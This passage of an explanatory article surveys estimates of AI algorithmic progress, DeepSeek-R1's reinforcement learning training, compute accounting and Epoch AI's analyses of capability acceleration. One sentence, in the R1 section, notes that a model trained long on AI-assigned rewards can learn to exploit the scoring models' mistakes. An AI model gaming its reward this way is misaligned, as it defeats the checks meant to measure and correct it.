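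Some savings may shrink with scale. Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs but harms large enough ones. For such an innovation, a small baseline would give a faster rate of progress than a large one.

### Matching a capability score

Prediction error on a fixed text says little about models that write code or solve mathematics problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore measured efficiency with the ability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They modelled a system's ability as

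ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they looked at families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. They had enough data for three, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

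When k is small, compute explains little of the gain in ability, so the method attributes more of it to algorithms. Estimated algorithmic progress is 4× a year with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. Across the families and their confidence intervals, estimates range from 1× to 50×. Although the method matches no particular model, it depends heavily on three model families from one company.

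The estimate also depends on which later systems are chosen. The factor of 6 a year is based on models that set capability records, some of which may have done so because of a large budget. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the highest b, they got a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Using one k for all models assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This formula rules out the dependence on the baseline that Gundlach and colleagues describe, so the estimate cannot show it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too little data to test it.

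### Catch-up progress

The highest of these estimates measures something more practical, which is how quickly the compute needed to build a model of a given capability falls once somebody has built one. Scher (2025) calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis written for the technical governance team of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is the amount by which better algorithms would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Measuring it requires estimating how older methods would have performed at a scale that nobody tried.

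Catch-up can be much faster because later developers can learn from the finished model. In distillation, they train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not by itself advance the frontier. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because developers trying to catch up will use whatever models they can get.

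Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median threshold gives a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most gives a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

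The separate estimates of algorithmic progress are 8.6 times a year at a score of 20, 210 at 25, about 30,000 at 45 and 2.1 at 50. The baseline for each threshold is the first model in the data to pass it. At 45 that was xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, a difference too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress. Without Grok 3, the estimate at that threshold is still more than 3,000 times a year. GPT-4 scored 21.5 but is the baseline for the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models of the time lack either a score or a compute estimate.

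In a more extreme case cited by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

A critic in the discussion of Scher's post argued that his results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which had unusually large training budgets for their ability. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought that catching up with Grok or Llama should be measured separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their predictions for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, and the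 critic predicted about 13-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

In a newer experiment that starts from a Transformer, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) combined public training recipes with public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Their baseline was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold over the six years, a third of the product of the two factors. This is equivalent to 1.57-fold a year.

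| Study | What newer models have to match | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | A given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The error of an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | GPT-2's recipe and data, on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
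| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | A given ability score | To 2025 | 6 or 9 times |
| Scher | The first model past each score threshold | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times |

The estimates measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Patel and Han's rate leaves out the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which had happened by 2019, and their models were too small to benefit fully from changes that help mainly at scale. Their result also depends on their choice of benchmarks, which are in ordinary English prose. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code and patents, did much worse on these benchmarks than models trained on OpenWebText, but a coding test might have reversed the order. The two highest estimates use benchmark scores that reflect some training after the initial text-prediction stage, but their compute figures mostly leave that training out, which makes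 recent models look more efficient.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they are not three measurements of the same quantity. The first is the 2024 study's figure for training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using models.

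In Epoch AI's 2026 article, Ho puts the current rate of algorithmic progress at around 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, which Ho finds strange because their designs are not very different. He suspects that better data and the greater benefit of some innovations at scale explain much of the gap, but he isn't sure they are enough.

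## Reasoning models and what now counts as one system

Until 2024, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing text. Post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant, typically used about a hundredth as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Pretraining compute was therefore a fair guide to how advanced a model was, and one score per benchmark was usually enough to describe it, but neither measure is reliable for reasoning models.

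### What changed with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview on 12 September. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Accuracy rose as OpenAI trained the model for longer and as the finished model spent more time on each question, so developers could now use extra compute for answering as well as for training.

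The gains were largest on problems that need several steps. On the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% of the 2024 questions right with one attempt at each. o1-preview got 44.6% and the full o1 got 74.4%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 90.8%. On some ordinary writing tasks, human graders did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. A history of AI based on mathematics exams would therefore show a much larger jump in September 2024 than one based on general knowledge or writing.

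Epoch AI notes that o1 did not need much more training compute than GPT-4o. But OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so most public knowledge of the method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models built on the same pretrained base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions written by people. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with the known results and by running code against tests. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

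The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that a program can check and that the model solves some of the time.

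R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was graded. This is a cleaner comparison than GPT-4o with o1 because the same pretrained model was used before and after. During training, the model began writing much longer answers, checking its work and trying other approaches.

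Reinforcement learning may not have created all of that ability. The base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The training curve also jumps at about step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (pieces of words), so a change of setting can look like a sudden advance even within one training run.

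R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The last two columns of the table give the AIME score and the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
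|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuned on the best answers from the previous stage and on other material | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Added 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

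DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in R1's second round of fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include the model. DeepSeek kept the helpfulness and safety rewards for the end because other AI models assigned them, and a model trained on such rewards for a long time can learn to exploit the scoring models' mistakes.

The later training stages made R1 far more pleasant to use but hardly better at the AIME, and they lowered its scores on some other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. R1 was also only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, where checking an answer takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning.

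DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI, the capability index described earlier, and R1 scores 139.7. The two models came out 25 days apart, but the 6.6-point difference is more than a year's progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports for non-reasoning models.

### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind R1's gains took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining the base model. For OpenAI's models, the best evidence is a chart from the launch of o3 in April 2025, four months after o1 came out. It shows a tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3. OpenAI's presenters did not explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI argues that it must refer to reinforcement learning, because an early version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute.

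If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this pace could not last, since the largest training runs already used more than 10^26 FLOP in total. At that pace, reinforcement learning would go from R1's level to 10^26 FLOP in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems could slow it sooner.

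The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is also a poor guide to results. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 after a reinforcement learning stage of roughly 10^23 FLOP, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning achieved impressive scores with less than 10^20 FLOP. Both were first trained on reasoning generated by stronger models, R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft, so these figures exclude much of the training that contributed to their scores.

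Researchers know less about the returns to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits S-shaped curves to results from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Extra compute brings large gains in the middle of such a curve but small ones near the top, so it isn't safe to extrapolate the rapid early gains in a straight line.

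Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's benchmark data. Ord finds that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute per answer. On these figures, ten times more training compute helps only about as much as three times more compute per answer. Another 10,000-fold increase from R1's $1 million would cost $10 billion at the same prices. Ord expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

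Epoch AI sounds more optimistic than Ord in its 2025 article, claiming that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The two findings are compatible, because Epoch AI compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, while Ord compares it with thinking time. Epoch AI was also describing a period when post-training used so little compute that tripling it took little extra compute.

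### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, in February 2025. It scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, higher than any earlier non-reasoning model but lower than o1, which came out ten weeks before it and scores 142.7. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scores 150.0, 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute.

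Epoch AI explains the reversal with rough numbers, supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning methods can reduce the pretraining needed by about a factor of ten, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would give the same performance. The factor of ten is an estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. But if it is even roughly right, OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 and still spend much less on the final training run.

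OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments, too much time and more training problems than the company had, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the AI news site Transformer, quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". GPT-4.5 scores 3.3 points higher than that model on the ECI, but a higher score on a general index does not guarantee better performance on the task a developer cares about most.

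Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the roughly hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations. A forecast of GPT-5's compute based on its generation number would have been badly wrong.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch AI found that most of the best models released since then had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as examples. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, which comes to about 56-fold. Those runs produced other models, such as xAI's Grok 4, which scores 146.9 on the ECI. The systems that set compute records in these years were therefore different from the ones that set capability records.

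Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large part of total compute, developers can no longer triple post-training compute without greatly increasing the total. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### What the compute figures leave out

GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but more over its whole development. Epoch AI estimates from press reports and projections that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to answering users. Reinforcement learning probably adds to the compute used for experiments, because developers have to find out which problems and rewards work.

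A second omission is the compute behind training data that other models generated. Llama-Nemotron Ultra benefited from R1's training, but its total excludes that training. The same problem arises when a company uses a large model to write examples for a smaller one. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself pose a similar problem. R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1 includes the compute for generating them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company counts its own models' compute the same way.

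Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after release. Two copies of the same reasoning model have the same training compute even if one spends a hundred times longer on each question, and the slower one may score much higher.

### One name, many scores

OpenAI reported three AIME results in its first announcement of o1, each for a different way of using the model. The model scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 answers.

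Developers now sell many of these variations under related names. On Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. This 18-point spread is more than a year's progress at the rate Epoch AI reports for reasoning models, which is 14 points a year. Effort settings, which control how long a model thinks, add further versions. Another Epoch AI dataset has entries such as "GPT-5 mini (medium)" and "GPT-5 nano (high)", but the September table gives one score per model name.

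The software around a model can matter even more than its effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. The model scores well if it finishes levels in few moves compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each position, passes its moves to the game and controls what the model can remember from earlier turns.

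ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
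|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores under the two harnesses, 62.7% for Standard and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, came out on the same day but used different effort settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the harness. The Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort makes almost no difference under the Provider Adapter, where Astra scores 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, but it makes a large difference under the Standard harness. Even there, more effort does not always help, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

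ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

OpenAI had objected to the generic set-up five weeks before Astra's release. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders describe tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness in use at the time dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. It also discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%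 to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. This is a good way to measure what customers get, but settings differ between developers, so a comparison between companies would then partly measure their software.

Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. Under that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large for models released two months apart. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* avoids part of the problem by plotting a model's effort levels as connected points, so readers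 can see the range of results for each model name.

### Was GPT-5 a large advance?

The size of an advance also depends on which earlier system it is measured against. The table compares GPT-5 with five earlier OpenAI models, using Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how the yearly rate changes if the earlier model's score moves to either end of its 90% interval. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150.

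| Comparator | Released | GPT-5's lead | Time between | Points a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23.8 | 29 months | 9.9 | 8.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21.2 | 15 months | 17.2 | 15.7 to 20.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7.3 | 8 months | 11.5 | 9.8 to 14.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12.4 | 5 months | 28.1 | 24.0 to 34.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.9 | 4 months | 9.5 | 4.8 to 15.1 |

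GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is eight times its lead over o3, but both comparisons imply progress of about 10 points a year. People who disagreed about whether GPT-5 was a large advance could therefore still agree about the speed of progress. Measuring from GPT-4o gives a faster rate, because GPT-4o scored only 2.6 points more than GPT-4 after 14 months, and nearly all of the gain since GPT-4 came in the 15 months that followed. Measuring from GPT-4.5 gives the fastest rate, but this compares a reasoning model with one that had no reasoning training.

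Wildeford's *GPT-5* reports that the model did about as well as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA, failed to beat Grok 4 on two ARC-AGI tests, and improved on FrontierMath in line with the existing trend. The article's subtitle calls GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". The table is consistent with both halves of the subtitle, since a user who switched from GPT-4o gained 21 points, while one who switched from o3 gained 3.

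Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the impression that progress had stalled to people's expectations. GPT-4 had been much better than GPT-3.5, and many people expected GPT-5 to bring a similar leap. On the ECI, GPT-4 is 13.2 points above the oldest version of GPT-3.5 in Epoch AI's table, and GPT-5 is 12.4 points above GPT-4.5. GPT-5's gain looked smaller in August 2025 because OpenAI had already released o1 and o3.

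Epoch AI compared whole generations of GPT models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first pair of releases was 33.5 months apart and the second 29 months, so the horizon doubled about every 6.5 months and then about every 6.2 months. By this measure, progress was slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the multiple was smaller.

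Epoch AI's comparison of individual benchmarks is less informative. Epoch chose tests that people often cited at the time and that the earlier model had done poorly on, which favours large gains for both generations. Few tests were both easy enough to measure GPT-3 and hard enough to measure GPT-5.

### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 was easier to use as a marker partly because it had no close rival for so long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while o1 had the second-longest lead, just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

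Some of those changes are tiny, such as Claude 3 Opus passing GPT-4 by 0.3 points and GPT-5 Pro passing GPT-5 by the same margin. If a new leader had to beat the old one by at least a point, Epoch AI's September table would show 13 changes instead of 17, and the median lead would last eight weeks. GPT-5's lead would last 103 days instead of 61. Leads would therefore still be short if trivial improvements weren't counted, although the length of any one model's lead depends heavily on the rule.

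At 14 points a year, the record rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a recent leader, is 5.9 points wide, so the order of neighbouring leaders is often uncertain, and a later update of the index could change that order. The usual marker for the start of reasoning models, o1-preview, never held the record on this table because the smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scores 0.9 points higher. That difference is well within the uncertainty of both scores.

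## Whether progress sped up in 2024, and which model marks the change

Many accounts date a faster pace of progress to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI has examined this claim three times and found a speed-up each time. Its estimates of the speed-up's date and size changed with the models it counted and the shape of the trend line it fitted.

### A bend in April 2024

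Epoch AI's first analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which changed hands 17 times. The fitted curve consists of two straight lines that have to meet:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Epoch AI fitted the scores with one yearly rate of increase before a break date and another after it. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. In this fit, the score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

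A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by factors of about 13 and 6. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than the straight one in 80% to 90% of samples, depending on the score.

The evidence that progress sped up is fairly strong, but the date is uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024. The best estimate is one day before the release of a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is not usually treated as a milestone. Applying the same method to METR's 50% time horizon instead gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

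### Eight curves, tested on later models

A bend is only one kind of acceleration. Progress could also speed up gradually, in which case no model marks the change. The first analysis did not test this, but Epoch AI's report of April 2026 compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | No change of pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a possible change of pace |
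| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break chosen from the data | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

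Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning tasks. To test how well the curves forecast, it fitted them to only the early models and compared their predictions with the results of models from the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024.

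Epoch AI also selected the models in four ways. The first used the models that set records, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by holding the best score constant until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. A daily series keeps a period with many small releases from counting for more than a period with a few large ones.

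Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best forecasts on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The main conclusions held under all four ways of selecting models.

Several of the gradually accelerating curves also did well, so the data do not clearly distinguish a sudden change from a smooth one. The split between reasoning models and the rest also has an advantage that the other curves lack, because Epoch AI decided which models counted as reasoning models in 2026, when it already knew how they had performed. Testing a curve on later data guards against badly estimated slopes, but it can't remove hindsight from the choice of groups.

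WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change of pace.

### Where the two lines begin and end

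Epoch AI updated the split in September 2026 and reported 14 points a year for reasoning models against 6 for the rest. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All other models, including GPT-4.5, count as non-reasoning.

Some of the later models are plainly mislabelled as reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, does not reason at length before it answers. Correcting its label would not change the non-reasoning record, because it scores 137.5, slightly less than GPT-4.5. Correcting the label of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, would set a new non-reasoning record of 140.6. Moonshot released a separate version called Kimi K2 Thinking four months later.

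Adding Kimi K2 to the ten non-reasoning record-setters raises the slope of their trend line from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year. Adding Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists in its "Instruct" version, would raise the slope further, to 7.8, although the model's score is very uncertain. By 2025 developers could use reasoning models to write training data for other models, so it is debatable whether these late releases represent the old way of building models.

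The slope of the reasoning line barely changes when any one model is removed. It is 14.2 points a year with all 13 record-setters, 13.9 without the first (o1-mini) and 14.0 without the last (Claude Fable 5, from June 2026). Almost all the uncertainty about the speed-up comes from uncertainty about the earlier pace.

### How much depends on GPT-4

GPT-4 strongly affects the trend line for non-reasoning models, as the first section showed. The next table compares several versions of that line with the reasoning models' 14.2 points a year.

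| Non-reasoning models in the fit | Points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ten record-setters | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| The ten plus Kimi K2 | 7.0 | 2.0 times |
| The ten plus Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max | 7.8 | 1.8 times |
| The ten without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 times |
| Only the five that came out before o1-mini | 2.3 | 6.2 times |
| Those five without GPT-4 | 11.5 | 1.2 times |

The last two rows use only models whose developers could not have known about o1, so in principle they are the cleanest baseline. They are also the least stable, because removing one model makes the earlier pace five times as fast.

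There is a good case for treating GPT-4 as an outlier. A line fitted to the other nine record-setting models and extended back to March 2023 gives a score of 116.2 for that month. GPT-4 scores 126.2, about 11 months ahead of the line. Anthropic's best models that year were close to the line. Claude 2 scores 119.5 against a predicted 119.8, and Claude Instant scores 121.1 against 120.6. On this reading, OpenAI got far ahead with one model while other developers advanced at 10 or 11 points a year, and the record did not rise until they caught up.

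The pace looks even steadier without OpenAI. Among all other developers, the record for non-reasoning models rose 12.6 points a year from Meta's LLaMA-65B, in February 2023, to February 2025. Their record for reasoning models then rose 13.9 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 to Claude Fable 5, only 1.1 times as fast.

However, these developers began 16 points behind GPT-4, and catching up is usually faster than advancing the frontier. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in February 2024, and over the next year these developers' best non-reasoning score rose by about 10 points. Measured from February 2024, the speed-up is 1.4 times.

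The case for keeping GPT-4 is that the best available AI hardly improved during the year GPT-4 led the index. Dropping it also removes most of the period that the line is supposed to describe. The other nine models came out between February 2024 and February 2025, five of them after o1-mini. Their trend of 10.8 points a year therefore covers only one year, much of which overlaps with the reasoning era.

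Older models can extend the baseline without GPT-4. In the first analysis, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.6 almost two years later, a gain of about 4 points a year. This suggests the pace before 2024 was slow and GPT-4 merely brought two years of progress early. But Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The gain would be 2 points a year if GPT-3.5's true score were at the top of its 90% interval, and 11 if it were at the bottom.

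A speed-up on the ECI is likely, because nearly every version of the comparison shows one, but its size is not known to within a factor of two. "About twice as fast" is a reasonable summary of how the record moved, while 1.2 to 1.4 times is easier to defend as an estimate of how much faster the whole field was improving its methods.

### The jump at o1

Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models allows for a jump in scores as well as a change in the rate of progress. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line is at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above its non-reasoning line at 132.6. At the earlier rate of 6.4 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed almost nine months to gain that much.

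Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning line is at 132.4 on the same day, so the jump is 4.9 points. That is almost the same size as the jump with GPT-4 included, but at 10.8 points a year it equals only five and a half months of progress.

The 6.6-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 supports a jump of about this size. Unlike the two fitted lines, this comparison does not depend on GPT-4 or on any trend.

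The 4.7-point difference is small compared with the scatter of individual models. Epoch AI's 90% prediction intervals for that date run from 133.3 to 140.6 for the next record-setting reasoning model and from about 127 to 138 for the next record-setting non-reasoning model. The jump is visible because a series of models lies above the old line, and o1-preview's score alone would not have been enough to establish it.

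### Why the fitted break comes before o1

The bend in the ECI comes five months before the first reasoning model, which is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration. METR's data have the same problem. Fitting two joined lines to METR's record-setting models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, puts the bend before mid-May 2024 in 95% of cases. The middle half of the results runs from late February to early May. Epoch AI used a similar method and much the same data but estimated October 2024, so the data don't fix the date precisely.

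Part of the explanation is that both methods force the two lines to meet, so they cannot represent a jump. If the true pattern is a jump in September followed by a steeper line, the best-fitting joined lines will bend before September to reach the higher level in time. In Epoch AI's September update, the reasoning line, if extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A method that rules out a jump could plausibly put the bend anywhere between that date and September, a range that includes 8 April. The narrow-looking intervals do not account for this, because they are calculated as if the lines must meet.

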